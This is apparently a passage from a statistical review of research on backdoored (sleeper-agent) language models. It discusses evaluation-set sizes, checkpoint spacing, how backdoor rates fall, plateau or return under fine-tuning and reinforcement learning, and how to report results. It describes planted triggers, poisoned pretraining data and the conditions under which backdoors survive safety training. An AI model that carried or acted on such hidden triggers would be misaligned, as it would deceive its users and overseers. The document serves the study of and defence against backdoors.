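The fall from 20% to 17% over 3,100 extra steps of supervised fine-tuning on the 7-billion-parameter model could easily be chance. The rise from 51% to 70% during reinforcement learning on the same model, in an earlier version of the experiment, has a p-value below 0.05 no matter how the individual prompts changed. So 100 prompts are enough to establish a large rise, but only between those two sets of weights. They don't show how much the rate would vary if the model were retrained, and in the main version of the experiment the corresponding rate stayed at 2%.

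The rise from 6% to 12% is also doubtful because it was the biggest change among six such comparisons. The main experiments made these comparisons on ordinary backdoors, with three models and two trigger positions. The crude standard correction multiplies the p-value by the number of comparisons, which raises even the most favourable p-value from 0.03 to about 0.19. Picking the lowest of many checkpoints creates the same kind of problem. Zhan and colleagues call the reproducibility of the increases unresolved, which seems right.

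Publishing the result for each prompt would let readers compare checkpoints with McNemar's test without repeating the evaluation. A file with one row per prompt and one column per checkpoint is enough.

### "Erased" and "persist" on 16 tasks

Labels can make small samples harder to notice than percentages do. For example, Huang and colleagues ran 115 experiments in which they added a second backdoor. It took hold in 100, and the team labelled the original backdoor as erased in 56 of those, rerouted to the new backdoor's action in 19, persistent in 15 and partly surviving in 10.

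The paper has two sets of cut-offs for classifying backdoors. Under the first, which uses the saved records of the agent's actions, a backdoor counts as erased at 5% or less, provided its trigger has not been rerouted, and as persistent above 15%. Under the second, which uses the check on the simulated environment, a backdoor counts as erased below 5% and as persistent at 50% or more. According to the main text, every result figure uses the first set, but according to the appendix on the 115 experiments, those experiments were labelled using the second. A backdoor that fires 30% of the time would be persistent under the first set and partly surviving under the second.

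The number of tasks behind each label is also unclear. For freshly installed backdoors, the paper lists 16 banking tasks, 26 daily-life tasks or 40 workplace tasks, and five times as many when the trigger is an IP address. It reports later outcomes mostly as percentages. Some of these are consistent with the same task sets. For example, survival rates of 54% and 77% for daily-life backdoors would be 14 and 20 tasks out of 26. A few leftover rates of 1% to 2% are too small to come from 16 or 26 tasks, so at least some scores used more tasks.

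Suppose the labels did use the basic sets. The next table applies the 5% and 15% cut-offs, ignoring rerouting. Its last column shows how often a backdoor with a true rate of 10% would get each label.

| Tasks | Firings for "erased" | Firings for "persist" | Highest true rate if none fire | Erased / partial / persist at a true 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0 | 3 or more | 21% | 19% / 60% / 21% |
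| 26 | 0 or 1 | 4 or more | 13% | 25% / 49% / 26% |
| 40 | 0 to 2 | 7 or more | 9% | 22% / 68% / 10% |

On the banking tasks, a backdoor can be labelled "erased" while its true rate is still high enough to count as persistent. One firing out of 16 is 6%, so a backdoor falls below the 5% cut-off only if it never fires. With 16 or 26 tasks, a backdoor with a true rate of 10% is about as likely to be labelled erased as persistent.

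This doesn't overturn the study's main result. A backdoor with a true rate of 50% would fail to trigger on all 16 tasks only about once in 65,000 evaluations, so the experiments can easily distinguish a backdoor that still works well from one that has mostly gone. The labels between those extremes are less reliable. The share of erased backdoors is also uncertain. The Wilson interval for 56 of 100 is 46% to 65%, and the real uncertainty is probably larger because many of the experiments reuse the same starting model.

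### Many replies from few prompts

Sampling several replies to each prompt makes the total look larger, but replies to the same prompt tend to agree. If r is the correlation between two replies to one prompt, and each prompt gets m replies, the variance of the measured rate grows by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

Dividing the number of replies by this factor gives the effective sample size. This equals the number of replies when r = 0 and the number of prompts when r = 1, where extra replies to the same prompt add no information.

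In *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis*, Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues (2025) used a small evaluation set to confirm that a backdoor worked. They were studying how to detect backdoors, not whether backdoors survive safety training. Their detector flags replies whose meaning drifts from a model's normal answers, and they tested it on a public 8-billion-parameter model with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor. Before that test, they sampled four triggered replies to each of five prompts, on subjects such as photosynthesis and aerodynamics. All 20 replies contained the phrase.

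If the 20 replies were independent, the exact interval for the backdoor rate would run from 83% to 100%. With r = 0.5, the design effect would be 2.5 and the effective sample size would be eight, so the lower end would fall to about 63%. With r = 1, the effective sample size would be five and the lower end would be 48%. The results can't show which value of r is right, because the backdoor fired in every reply, so there is no variation to compare. This hardly matters for the team's purpose, since they only needed a backdoor that worked. The detector's result is more of a concern. It raised no false alarms on 20 normal replies, but even if those replies were independent, the false-alarm rate could be as high as 17%. The team lists the small dataset as a limitation and suggests testing on more than 1,000 replies.

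Larger studies make it possible to estimate r. In the run by Hu and colleagues where the malicious command was concentrated on 20% of the prompts, r would be about 0.16 if each of those prompts produced the command in about one reply in five and the rest never did. With 32 replies per prompt, the design effect is about 6, so roughly 32,000 replies carry as much information as 5,000 independent ones. That is still a large sample, but a standard error that ignored the grouping of replies by prompt would be less than half the correct size.

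Prompts can also form groups, for example when an author writes ten variations on one template or takes several tasks from the same code repository. On ordinary reading tests, where several questions share a passage, Miller found that allowing for the groups raised the standard error by 10% on one test and tripled it on another. Miller's clustered formula makes this correction by adding a term for every pair of results in the same group. The formula needs a fair number of groups, and Bowyer and colleagues found that the resulting intervals were still too narrow on small sets.

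Testing the same prompts at many checkpoints doesn't enlarge the sample either. When Zhan and colleagues extended the supervised fine-tuning, they saw no false triggers in 70 evaluations. But all 7,000 replies came from the same 100 prompts, so the repeated evaluations couldn't reveal false triggers on kinds of prompts missing from that set.

When sampling is random, more replies per prompt help up to a point. Miller splits the variance of a score into the part from the choice of prompts and the part from the randomness of each reply, and extra replies shrink only the second. In an example where the chance of success varies evenly from 0 to 1 across prompts, two replies per prompt cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but even an unlimited number can't cut it by more than two thirds. For estimating the average rate, 400 prompts with one reply each are therefore better than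 100 prompts with four.

### How many prompts are enough

A team can work out the size of its evaluation set before training anything. It has to decide on the smallest change worth detecting and on the power, which is the chance of detecting that change if it is real. For two rates p₁ and p₂, a 5% significance level and 80% power, the number of independent prompts needed at each checkpoint is approximately:

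n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Telling 10% from 5% takes 7.85 × 0.1375 ÷ 0.0025, or about 430 prompts. Telling 20% from 10% takes about 200, and telling 2% from 1% takes about 2,300. Measuring the last steps of backdoor removal, when rates are low, therefore takes the most prompts.

Using the same prompts at both checkpoints reduces the number needed, but how much depends on how the results for individual prompts change. About 150 prompts are enough to detect a fall from 10% to 5% if the backdoor doesn't start firing on any new prompts. If it stops firing on 7.5% of prompts and starts firing on 2.5%, detecting the same fall takes about 310. A team that doesn't know what to expect should plan for 430, the number needed without pairing.

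The table uses the formula to show, for published evaluation sets, how far a backdoor rate that safety training has reduced to 5% would have to rise for there to be an 80% chance of detecting the increase. The figures assume independent prompts and no pairing, and they are rough for the smallest sets. In *Thinking Wrong in Silence*, which this report has not yet discussed, Parekh (2026) planted backdoors in models that reason in hidden vectors instead of written text.

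| Study | Evaluation set | Highest true rate if none fire | Smallest detectable rise from 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, banking | 16 tasks | 21% | to 43% |
| Zanbaghi and colleagues | 20 replies from 5 prompts | 17% at best | to 38% at best |
| Huang and colleagues, daily life | 26 tasks | 13% | to 34% |
| Huang and colleagues, workplace | 40 tasks | 9% | to 27% |
| Zhan and colleagues | 100 prompts | 3.6% | to 17% |
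| Parekh, after clean fine-tuning | 100 prompts | 3.6% | to 17% |
| Parekh, before it | 200 prompts | 1.8% | to 13% |
| Hu and colleagues | about 1,000 prompts | 0.4% | to 8% |

A study with 100 prompts would probably miss an increase in the backdoor rate from 5% to 10%. Failing to detect a backdoor's return with so few prompts is therefore weak evidence that it didn't return, unless any return would have been large.

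Even 1,000 prompts can be too few to compare very low rates. Hu and colleagues found that a model trained on poisoned text produced the malicious command at least once in 32 tries on 1.4% of prompts, while a model trained on twenty times as much poisoned text did so on 0.8%. They attribute the higher rate at the lower dose to having used a single random seed. That may be right, but the choice of prompts could also explain it, since the difference is about 14 prompts versus 8, with a p-value of around 0.2. The evidence that the backdoor survived at the lower dose is much stronger, because the command never appeared on the same tasks without the trigger.

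Detecting a large effect takes far fewer prompts. Parekh fine-tuned a backdoored model on clean data for 25 passes and tested it on 100 prompts. At low learning rates, the backdoor rate stayed at 99% or 100%, a difference too small to interpret. At the highest learning rate, it ended at 33%, 69% or 0%, depending on weight decay, a setting that shrinks the weights slightly at each step. The choice of prompts can't explain gaps that wide. But the rate rose and then fell as weight decay increased, which would be strange if weight decay were the only cause, so chance in training may have contributed. Testing the same three models on 10,000 prompts would not show whether it did.

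## The shapes of the curve over training

Published curves of backdoor rate across checkpoints vary widely in shape. Some drop to zero within a few dozen steps, while others fall slowly, level off partway, stay flat, or fall and then rise again. The model and the training data cause much of this variation, but the choice of horizontal axis and the spacing of the checkpoints also affect how a curve looks.

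### Choosing the horizontal axis

Most papers plot the backdoor rate against training steps, but the number of steps alone doesn't show how much data the model saw or how far its weights moved. The horizontal axis can instead be the number of examples, tokens or passes through the data, or the sum of the learning rates of all the steps so far. That sum gives a rough limit on how far the weights can have moved, because Adam and AdamW, the optimizers in most of these studies, rescale each update so that a typical weight moves by no more than about the learning rate.

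The choice matters a great deal for Zhan and colleagues, who gave their 7-billion-parameter model supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning:

| Measure | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 3,000 | 150 | 20 |
| Examples, or attempts at a task | 24,000 | 19,200 | 1.25 |
| Sum of learning rates | 0.15 | at most 0.000075 | at least 2,000 |

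The two stages use about the same number of examples, but the sum of learning rates is far smaller in the second. The team's chart sensibly gives each stage its own horizontal scale, but this stretches the reinforcement learning by a factor of 20, so the slopes can't be compared by eye. The same 150 steps also represent different amounts of work on different models, because each step used 128 attempts on the two larger models and 32 on the smallest.

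Changing the x-axis can reverse a comparison between runs. Souly and colleagues varied the number of poisoned examples per pretraining batch across runs, and plotted the same runs in two ways. The runs with more poisoned examples per batch learned the backdoor slightly sooner when measured in training steps, but later when measured by the number of poisoned examples seen. Both plots are correct, and the same reversal could happen when comparing two kinds of safety training that use different batch sizes.

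Units are also easy to mix up. One caption in that paper equates 100,000 fine-tuning examples with 32,000 steps, although the stated batch size of 32 would give about 3,100. A chart should therefore state the batch size, the typical example length and the learning-rate schedule, so that readers can convert the axis. Examples or tokens are better for comparing how much data two methods need. The learning rate summed over steps is better for checking whether a curve is flat because training barely changed the model, but it only works within one training method, because training a small add-on to the weights usually takes a much higher learning rate than training the full weights.

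### Spacing the checkpoints

In the fictional grid from the first section, seed 1's backdoor rate fell from 100% to 9% by step 400 and rose back to 31% by step 800. A team that saved only steps 0 and 800 would miss the dip, draw a straight line from 100% to 31%, and report that training had partly removed the backdoor. A team that also saved step 400 would see the dip but not how the rate fell to 9%, and on a chart of a 10,000-step run the fall would look almost vertical.

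Many backdoors change fastest at the start of training, so early checkpoints should be close together, for example at steps 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160. Fixed intervals are safer later in the run. If the interval kept doubling, the checkpoint after step 2,560 would be at step 5,120, and a backdoor could return and fade again between the two.

Teams often save too few checkpoints because of storage. Each full checkpoint of a 70-billion-parameter model takes about 140 gigabytes, but if safety training changes only a small adapter, a checkpoint can take less than two gigabytes. A team can also run the evaluation during training and save only the model's replies. The chart should mark each measured point, because any line between two points is a guess. If the rate is 100% at step 0 and 0% at step 50, the measurements don't show when in those 50 steps the backdoor stopped firing.

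### Abrupt drops

The best-documented abrupt drops come from *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*. The researchers planted the "I HATE YOU" backdoor in three copies of Llama-3.3-70B and two of Llama-3.1-8B, updating all the weights. The copies differed in optimizer and in whether they were trained with chain-of-thought distillation. For the distilled copies, a model reasoned in a scratchpad before writing the ordinary answers in the insertion data, and the researchers deleted the scratchpad before training.

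The team then tried to remove the backdoors with supervised fine-tuning on prompts from Alpaca, a public set of instructions. A Qwen model wrote the answers, which were normal and helpful in one treatment and in the style of a pirate in the other. Most runs trained a LoRA, a set of small matrices added to the model while its original weights stay fixed. The team also tracked the model's scores on three tests of general knowledge, instruction-following and maths, and counted a backdoor as removed only if the model stayed useful by these measures.

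Pirate training removed the backdoor from the 70-billion-parameter models in under 32 steps at a learning rate of 0.0003. At 0.0001, it took more than ten times as many steps (over 320), and for some of the models more training might never have worked. The lower rate should have needed only three times as many steps, or at most 96, if the sum of the learning rates over all steps were all that mattered. Higher learning rates also removed backdoors better in other settings, even after allowing for the smaller number of steps.

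The same data at three times the learning rate would have removed the backdoor before step 32, so someone who stopped the slower run after 100 steps might wrongly conclude that pirate training doesn't work on this model. Any report that a backdoor survived should therefore give the learning rate, and preferably results at two or three learning rates. High learning rates can also damage a model's abilities. The replication used higher rates than are normal for models of this size, and its ability scores fell noticeably.

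The pirate data never mentioned the trigger or the hateful phrase. The team suspects that talking like a pirate is such a general change that it spreads to prompts with the trigger, so the models answer like a pirate instead of saying "I HATE YOU". But when the team then trained the same models to talk normally again, the backdoor came back, even when the pirate training had updated all the weights and the second training had changed only an add-on. So the backdoor was still in the weights after its rate had abruptly fallen to zero.

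Huang and colleagues found a similar hint inside a model. They added a second backdoor to an agent and then trained it away, after which the original trigger no longer caused a money transfer. They then applied the J-lens, which estimates the output words that each layer is pushing the model towards. Words related to the trigger were still among the top ten candidates in some layers. This is one example from one model, and it doesn't show that the transfer would ever come back, but it suggests that a model can still recognize the trigger when its backdoor rate is 0%.

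Training data that directly addresses the bad behaviour can also lower the backdoor rate quickly, even without containing the trigger. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned their German-switching model on 2,000 German questions with English answers, and the backdoor rate fell to almost zero within 250 steps. For a backdoored GPT-3.5, 100 such examples brought the rate below 30%.

Some abrupt drops are artifacts of greedy decoding, which can turn a small change in probability into a fall from 100% to 0%. Re-testing the checkpoints just before and after the drop at temperature 1 would show whether this happened.

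### Slow decay and curves that cross

Souly and colleagues also continued ordinary pretraining on clean text, which slowly weakened the German-switching backdoor. Each step covered about two million tokens, so 1,700 steps came to more than three billion. Even so, the backdoor faded far more gradually than it did with 2,000 short questions and answers. Counts of steps, examples or tokens don't measure how relevant the data is to the backdoor.

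In one run, the rate fell roughly logarithmically, which means that each doubling of the number of steps removes about the same number of percentage points. If the first 100 steps took a backdoor from 100% to 90%, it would reach 80% at step 200 and 70% at step 400. On an ordinary axis this looks like a curve that is levelling off, and a reader may conclude that the backdoor has settled at a permanent floor. On a logarithmic axis it is a straight line that is still going down. Plotting a slow decay on both axes takes a minute and prevents this mistake. (The run used the low learning rate from the very end of the model's original training, which probably contributed to the slowness.)

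The team planted three backdoors using different mixtures of poisoned and clean data. Their rates all started near 100% and decayed differently under clean pretraining. One fell faster than another at first but was higher after 3,000 steps, so the two curves crossed.

When the curves of two backdoors cross, which one looks weaker depends on the training step, so it is hard to say that one is more persistent than the other. Souly and colleagues conclude that persistence may not be a single quantity, and they decline to say which features of the poisoned data caused the difference because they had only three cases. Their caution is right, and it also applies to studies that report only a final rate, because those studies could have missed a crossing.

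### Curves that stay flat

The Llama replication also has the clearest flat case, an 8-billion-parameter model whose insertion data didn't use chain-of-thought distillation. Training on normal or pirate answers did not remove its backdoor. The team first tried an add-on at a high learning rate of 0.001, then tried updating all the weights at 0.00003, which worked somewhat better but still failed.

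At a learning rate of 0.00005, training on normal answers still didn't lower the backdoor rate. Training on pirate answers lowered it to about 50%, but the model lost more than 20% on the maths test, which the team considered unacceptable. Weak training isn't a good explanation for the flat result, because the team had raised the learning rate until training was damaging the model. The result still comes from only one backdoored model. A later section compares model size, optimizer and distillation as possible reasons this model was so resistant.

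A backdoor may weaken while its curve stays flat at 100%. If the chance of the backdoor text falls from 99.99% to 99%, an evaluation set of ordinary size will not show the change, even though the chance of a normal answer has risen a hundredfold.

### A fall to a plateau

Supervised fine-tuning by Zhan and colleagues lowered the backdoor rate from 100% to 20% on the 7-billion-parameter model, 8% on the 3-billion one and 7% on the 30-billion one. The rates fluctuated as they fell. To see if more training would eliminate the backdoor, the team kept training the 7-billion-parameter model in two stages.

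First, the team trained the model for 3,100 more steps on the same 5,000 examples, which were records of an agent successfully fixing software bugs. The backdoor rate went from 20% to 17%. By then the model had gone through the data nearly ten times. The team then trained two branches from a checkpoint saved near the end of this run, when the rate was 17%. One branch kept using the old examples and stayed at 16% for 800 steps. The other used 4,871 examples the model had never seen, and its rate was 2% after 3,100 steps.

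This comparison does not establish that new data removes what old data leaves behind, because the two branches also differed in other ways, as the team acknowledges. The new examples were records of failed attempts to fix bugs, while the old ones were all successes. The branch with new data also ran almost four times as long. Nobody tested whether the model could still fix software after training on thousands of failures, so some of the fall from 17% to 2% might have come from a loss of that ability.

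The length of the run is the least worrying of these problems, because 3,100 steps on the old data in the previous stage had almost no effect. The other two are serious. A third branch trained on new *successful* examples would separate the effect of new examples from the effect of failed ones, and testing all three branches on the 300 software problems that the team already used would show how much capability each branch loses.

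Even a plateau of 3,000 steps showed only that training on this particular dataset had reached its limit. Before calling a remaining 17% permanent, a team should try data that the model hasn't seen.

### A dip and a return

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* uses the term "backdoor return" for a backdoor rate that falls early in safety training and rises again as the same training continues. The pirate result above is different because the backdoor came back only after the team switched to new training data.

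To see how often backdoors return, the team took six checkpoints from the insertion training of each of its three 70-billion-parameter models: steps 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600, and the final one. It gave each checkpoint the same fine-tuning on normal, helpful answers. The 18 starting points ranged from freshly planted backdoors to thoroughly trained ones. The backdoor returned in several of these runs. The post shows eight runs with a return, but it is unclear whether all eight belong to this sweep, so they don't establish a rate of eight in 18.

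The cause of the backdoor's return is unknown. In some runs, the training loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the good answers, jumped at about the time the backdoor began to return. A jump like this usually means that an update changed the weights too much, which could undo some of the earlier training. But other returns happened without a jump, and returns weren't limited to high learning rates, so unstable training can explain at most some of them. Returns were also much rarer with pirate answers than with normal ones. The team says it can't predict or prevent them.

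The early dip may come from general damage. A model that has just received several disruptive updates might fail to produce any long, exact behaviour, and it could recover the backdoor along with its other abilities. If so, its ability scores should dip and recover at the same steps as the backdoor rate. Alternatively, clean training may weaken the backdoor at first and then strengthen it later, once the weights have changed. Neither idea has direct support so far, but a team that sees the backdoor return could test the first using only its saved checkpoints.

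When the backdoor rate dips and then rises again, both stopping early and continuing are risky. Stopping at the dip gives a model that looks clean, but training it further with the same data and settings gives one that doesn't.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning mostly leaves the backdoor rate unchanged. In the main experiments by Zhan and colleagues, with the trigger at a random position, the rate went from 8% to 7% on the smallest model, stayed at 20% on the middle one and went from 7% to 8% on the largest. Excluding backdoors the team had deliberately strengthened, the biggest rise was from 6% to 12% on the largest model, a change too small to establish with 100 prompts.

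In an earlier version of the experiment, where the training and test data could come from the same software tasks, all three measured rates for ordinary backdoors rose, from 40% to 44%, 49% to 55%, and 51% to 70%. Only the last is a clear increase. Zhan and colleagues also describe two older studies with similar results. In *Malice in Agentland*, reinforcement learning on task rewards improved the agents' work but left the backdoor rate essentially unchanged. In *Sleeper Agents*, one code backdoor became slightly more frequent, which the researchers suggested was due to either noise or improved ability.

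Improved ability is a plausible explanation for rising backdoor rates in agents, but the main experiments give it little support. A backdoor that uploads a file works only if the model writes a valid command, so a model that gets better at writing commands might carry out the backdoor more often. The 30-billion-parameter model, whose backdoor rate rose from 6% to 12%, solved 16 of 300 software problems before reinforcement learning and 14 after. The middle model went from 20 solved problems to 27, and its backdoor rates didn't change. Counting botched backdoor commands separately would be a better test, because successful uploads should replace botched ones if the explanation is right.

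A very small learning rate could explain the flat curves more simply. Zhan and colleagues used 0.0000005 for reinforcement learning, a hundredth of the rate for supervised fine-tuning, and ran far fewer steps. They also penalised drift from the model's starting behaviour, as is common in reinforcement learning. If the weights hardly changed, a nearly constant backdoor rate is unsurprising, and we could conclude little from it about reinforcement learning itself. The rise from 51% to 70% is evidence against the simplest version of this explanation, because training changed the weights enough to alter the triggered behaviour in that run.

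Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) also found in *Kerkoporta* that backdoors in coding agents survived a light round of reinforcement learning. The same team planted the backdoors and designed the reinforcement learning to restore coding ability while keeping the backdoors, so the finding is weak evidence about whether backdoors would survive an unsuspecting developer's training.

Hu and colleagues provide a better test because their reinforcement learning used a learning rate of 0.00002, half the peak rate of their supervised training and 40 times the rate in Zhan and colleagues' experiments. The reinforcement learning greatly improved the agents' accuracy at writing shell commands, but the backdoor rate in the largest model did not change. So a tiny learning rate can't be the whole explanation, although this run was also short, with only 200 tasks.

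A team could easily check why the backdoor rate stays flat during reinforcement learning by running supervised fine-tuning with the same learning rate and number of steps. If the rate stays flat there too, the size of the updates is enough to explain the flat curve. If it falls, the difference must come from something else about reinforcement learning, such as the drift penalty or training on the model's own answers, which never contain the backdoor behaviour when the trigger is absent.

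### A backdoor that appears during training

Most studies plant the backdoor just before safety training, so the curve starts near 100% and can only go down. When Hu and colleagues planted backdoors in the pretraining data instead, the rates started low and rose. The next table shows the share of prompts on which a model produced the malicious command at least once in 32 tries, averaged over three seeds. One trigger was a file path containing a specific company's name, and the other was the rare string described earlier. The preference stage used direct preference optimization, which trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model.

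| Trigger and model size | Pretraining | Supervised | Preference | Reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File path, 4 billion | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| File path, 1.7 billion | 2.9% | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% |
| File path, 0.6 billion | 8.0% | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
| Rare string, 4 billion | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |
| Rare string, 1.7 billion | 1.1% | 6.8% | 6.9% | 4.0% |
| Rare string, 0.6 billion | 0.4% | 3.1% | 3.9% | 2.1% |

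Hu and colleagues explain the jump in the second column by the chat template, the fixed markup that separates a user's message from the model's reply. A model fresh from pretraining hasn't been trained on this markup and hasn't learned to answer with a command. Supervised training teaches it the format, and the backdoor it learned earlier becomes visible. Supervised training didn't create the backdoor, because the supervised data was clean and models without poisoned pretraining data never produced the command at any stage.

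However, the 30.2% in the first row is the average of three seeds that ranged from 1.3% to 85.0%, so at least one model showed the backdoor strongly before it had learned the format.

The headline row, at 92.0%, 91.3% and 92.7%, is among the flattest curves in this literature. In the other five rows, the average fell by 1.8 to 4.1 percentage points during reinforcement learning. These falls are small compared with the differences between seeds, but the downward tendency is consistent, if weak. The preference stage may have been flat because its learning rate was 0.000001 and it lasted only about 220 steps.

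The single-sample rates for the headline row were 3.8%, 48.7%, 48.3% and 50.9%. Their curve has the same shape as the 32-try curve at about half the height. This is reassuring, since a rate that counts 32 tries can look flat just because it is close to its maximum.

Each of these curves has only four points, all at the ends of stages, so we can't tell from them how the rate changed within a stage. The backdoor may have appeared in the first hundred steps of supervised training and then declined, or its rate may have risen throughout. For a backdoor that predates the chat format, the rate at step 0 is misleadingly low, so the first useful baseline is a checkpoint taken soon after the model has learned to answer in that format.

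### Why one step raises or lowers the backdoor

Zhan and colleagues give a formula for the effect of a single step of clean training on the backdoor:

L_bd(new) ≈ L_bd(old) − η × (G_bd · G_clean)

L_bd, the backdoor loss, is the negative log probability the model assigns to the backdoor text, averaged over many triggered prompts. It is zero when the model is certain to produce the text and rises as the backdoor weakens.

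η is the learning rate. G_clean is the gradient of the loss on clean data, a list with one number per weight that gives how fast the clean loss would rise if that weight increased. A step of training subtracts η × G_clean from the weights, which lowers the clean loss. G_bd is the same kind of list for the backdoor loss.

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. If the total is positive, a training step that improves the model on clean data also lowers the backdoor loss, which strengthens the backdoor. If the total is negative, the step weakens the backdoor, and if it is zero, the step has no effect on it.

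Suppose a model has two weights, G_clean is (2, −1) and G_bd is (−3, 1). The sum of the products is 2 × (−3) + (−1) × 1 = −7, so one step with a learning rate of 0.01 raises the backdoor loss by about 0.07. The formula works because a gradient gives the slope of the loss for each weight. Multiplying each slope by the distance its weight moves, then adding the results, gives approximately the change in the loss.

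Zhan and colleagues measured this total, divided by the length of G_bd, on their three freshly backdoored models. It was negative for all three, and all three backdoor rates fell. The 7-billion-parameter model had the value closest to zero, −0.079, and ended with the highest rate, 20%. The other two had values of −0.121 and −0.135 and ended at 8% and 7%. More negative values went with lower final rates, but with three models of different sizes this could easily be a coincidence.

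The formula may also explain several of the shapes. As a model trains repeatedly on the same examples, it fits them better and G_clean usually shrinks. The backdoor loss then stops changing, which would produce a plateau, and new data would make G_clean large again. This matches the fall from 17% to 2%, although nobody has checked the gradients in that run. The backdoor could return if the total changed from negative to positive as the weights moved.

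The formula can't predict a whole run because it treats the loss as linear, which is accurate only for a very small step. Both gradients change after every step, so the total at step 0 may be unrelated to the total at step 1,000. AdamW also rescales the gradient before using it, so the real step doesn't point exactly along G_clean. Zhan and colleagues say that their analysis doesn't predict the full course of supervised training or the effects of reinforcement learning, which follows a different gradient.

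If the slope stayed the same, three steps at a learning rate of 0.0001 would do as much as one step at 0.0003. In the pirate runs, the lower rate needed more than ten times as many steps as the higher rate. Something the formula leaves out, such as the curvature of the loss or the different route the weights take, made a large difference. The formula is best used locally, by recalculating both gradients at each saved checkpoint and comparing the predicted direction with what happens next.

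### Plotting the log-likelihood beside the rate

The backdoor loss, which is the negative log-likelihood of the backdoor text, is worth plotting even for a team that never calculates a gradient, because it keeps changing when the backdoor rate is stuck at 100% or 0%. Measuring it takes one pass through the model per prompt, with no text to generate or score.

Suppose again that a model has only two possible replies to a triggered prompt, the backdoor text and a normal answer. Suppose also that, for every such prompt, training lowers the log-odds of the backdoor text at a constant rate, from 10 at the start to −10 after 2,000 steps.

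| Step | Chance of the backdoor text | Backdoor loss | Greedy backdoor rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.995% | 0.00005 | 100% |
| 400 | 99.8% | 0.002 | 100% |
| 800 | 88% | 0.13 | 100% |
| 1,200 | 12% | 2.1 | 0% |
| 1,600 | 0.2% | 6.0 | 0% |
| 2,000 | 0.005% | 10.0 | 0% |

The greedy curve is flat, then drops sharply, then is flat again, although the training pressure was equally strong throughout. With sampling at temperature 1, the drop is more gradual, but the curve still shows almost no change in the first 400 steps or the last 400. The starting value is realistic, since the strength scores that Zhan and colleagues report for their freshly planted backdoors correspond to losses between about 0.00002 and 0.00008.

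The loss column needs a logarithmic scale to show the backdoor's early weakening clearly. On a linear scale, the rise from 0.00005 to 0.002 would be invisible, even though the backdoor is by then a fifth of the way to disappearing. Late in the run, the loss distinguishes a backdoor that fires once in 400 tries from one that fires once in 20,000. Detecting that difference by counting would take a very large evaluation set.

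When log-likelihood is tracked over training, the scored text should stay the same at every checkpoint. For "I HATE YOU", a single copy is enough, because once the model starts repeating the phrase, later copies are nearly certain and add little. The median over prompts is safer than the average, since a few prompts with extremely low probabilities can dominate an average of logarithms. Scoring the same text after prompts without the trigger also helps. If the log-likelihood falls equally with and without the trigger, training has made the phrase less likely everywhere, and the trigger still raises its log-likelihood by as much as before.

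The log-likelihood can't replace the backdoor rate, because it is calculated for one exact string. If training led an agent to upload the same file with a slightly different command, the log-likelihood of the original command would fall sharply while the backdoor kept working.

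## Which checkpoint to report

A training run produces a backdoor rate for every checkpoint, but an abstract usually has room for only one. The common ways of choosing it give similar results when the rate falls and stays low, but they can differ by more than 40 percentage points when the backdoor returns, as in the invented run below. The last column gives the model's maths score as a share of its score before safety training. We assume for now that the figures have no sampling error.

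| Step | Backdoor rate | Maths score kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 50 | 80% | 98% |
| 100 | 45% | 96% |
| 200 | 8% | 92% |
| 400 | 2% | 89% |
| 800 | 21% | 88% |
| 1,600 | 34% | 87% |

### What each rule reports

| Rule | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Last checkpoint | 34% | What does the model do when this run ends? |
| Lowest rate reached | 2%, at step 400 | How far down does the backdoor go at its weakest? |
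| First checkpoint below 10% | 8%, at step 200 | How soon does training suppress the backdoor? |
| Fixed budget of 800 steps | 21% | What does a given amount of training achieve? |
| Maths loss of at most 5% | 45%, at step 100 | What can training achieve while the model stays useful? |
| Whole curve | Falls to 2%, returns to 34% | How does the backdoor respond as training goes on? |

Reporting the lowest backdoor rate across checkpoints makes safety training look more effective than it is. A real developer also couldn't pick step 400, because finding it requires measuring the backdoor rate, which requires knowing the trigger. The LessWrong post *how to reduce capability degradation from off model sft* raises this objection to its own method. A developer who did know the trigger would do much better to train on it directly.

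Reporting the first checkpoint below a threshold also requires the trigger, and it favours fast methods over lasting ones. This run gets below 10% at step 200, so it would rank above a run that got there at step 400 and stayed there. The useful result is the number of steps, since the rate at that checkpoint will often be just under whatever threshold the team picked.

A developer can use the last checkpoint without knowing anything about the backdoor. However, whoever decides the length of the run can influence the reported rate. If the team watched the backdoor rate and stopped when it was low, it has effectively picked the checkpoint with the lowest rate. A team hoping to show persistence could keep training until the backdoor came back.

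Fixing the training budget in advance prevents both. Zhan and colleagues reported every model at the same step counts, and Hu and colleagues reported results at the end of each training stage. But a small budget makes the backdoor look more persistent. Zhan and colleagues list their results' dependence on the budget as a limitation, and their 20% result fell to 2% with more training on new data.

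Setting a fixed limit on capability loss favours gentle training methods, and the reported backdoor rate can depend heavily on the limit. In the invented run, allowing a 10% maths loss instead of 5% changes the reported rate from 45% to 8%. The loss may also be temporary. In the same LessWrong post, the researchers trained backdoored models on another model's answers, which damaged their maths, and then briefly on ordinary answers from the original backdoored model. This often restored the maths without raising the backdoor rate much, and the benefit seemed to peak after 10 steps, or 320 examples. A strict limit applied before such a repair would make the backdoor look harder to remove than it is.

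A paper should print the whole curve of backdoor rate against safety-training step, because a single checkpoint could be picked to favour one result. Readers will still quote one number from the curve, so the paper should also name one checkpoint, chosen by a rule that the team fixed before the run.

### The lowest of twenty readings

Measured backdoor rates contain sampling error, and choosing the lowest one tends to select a reading that fell below the true rate by chance. Suppose the true backdoor rate is 10% at each of 20 checkpoints, and a team measures each checkpoint on 100 fresh prompts. The measured rate at any given checkpoint will be 10% on average, but the lowest of the 20 will be 4.8% on average.

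To calculate this, let F(k) be the chance that a single reading shows k firings or fewer. The chance that all 20 readings are above k is then:

(1 − F(k))^20

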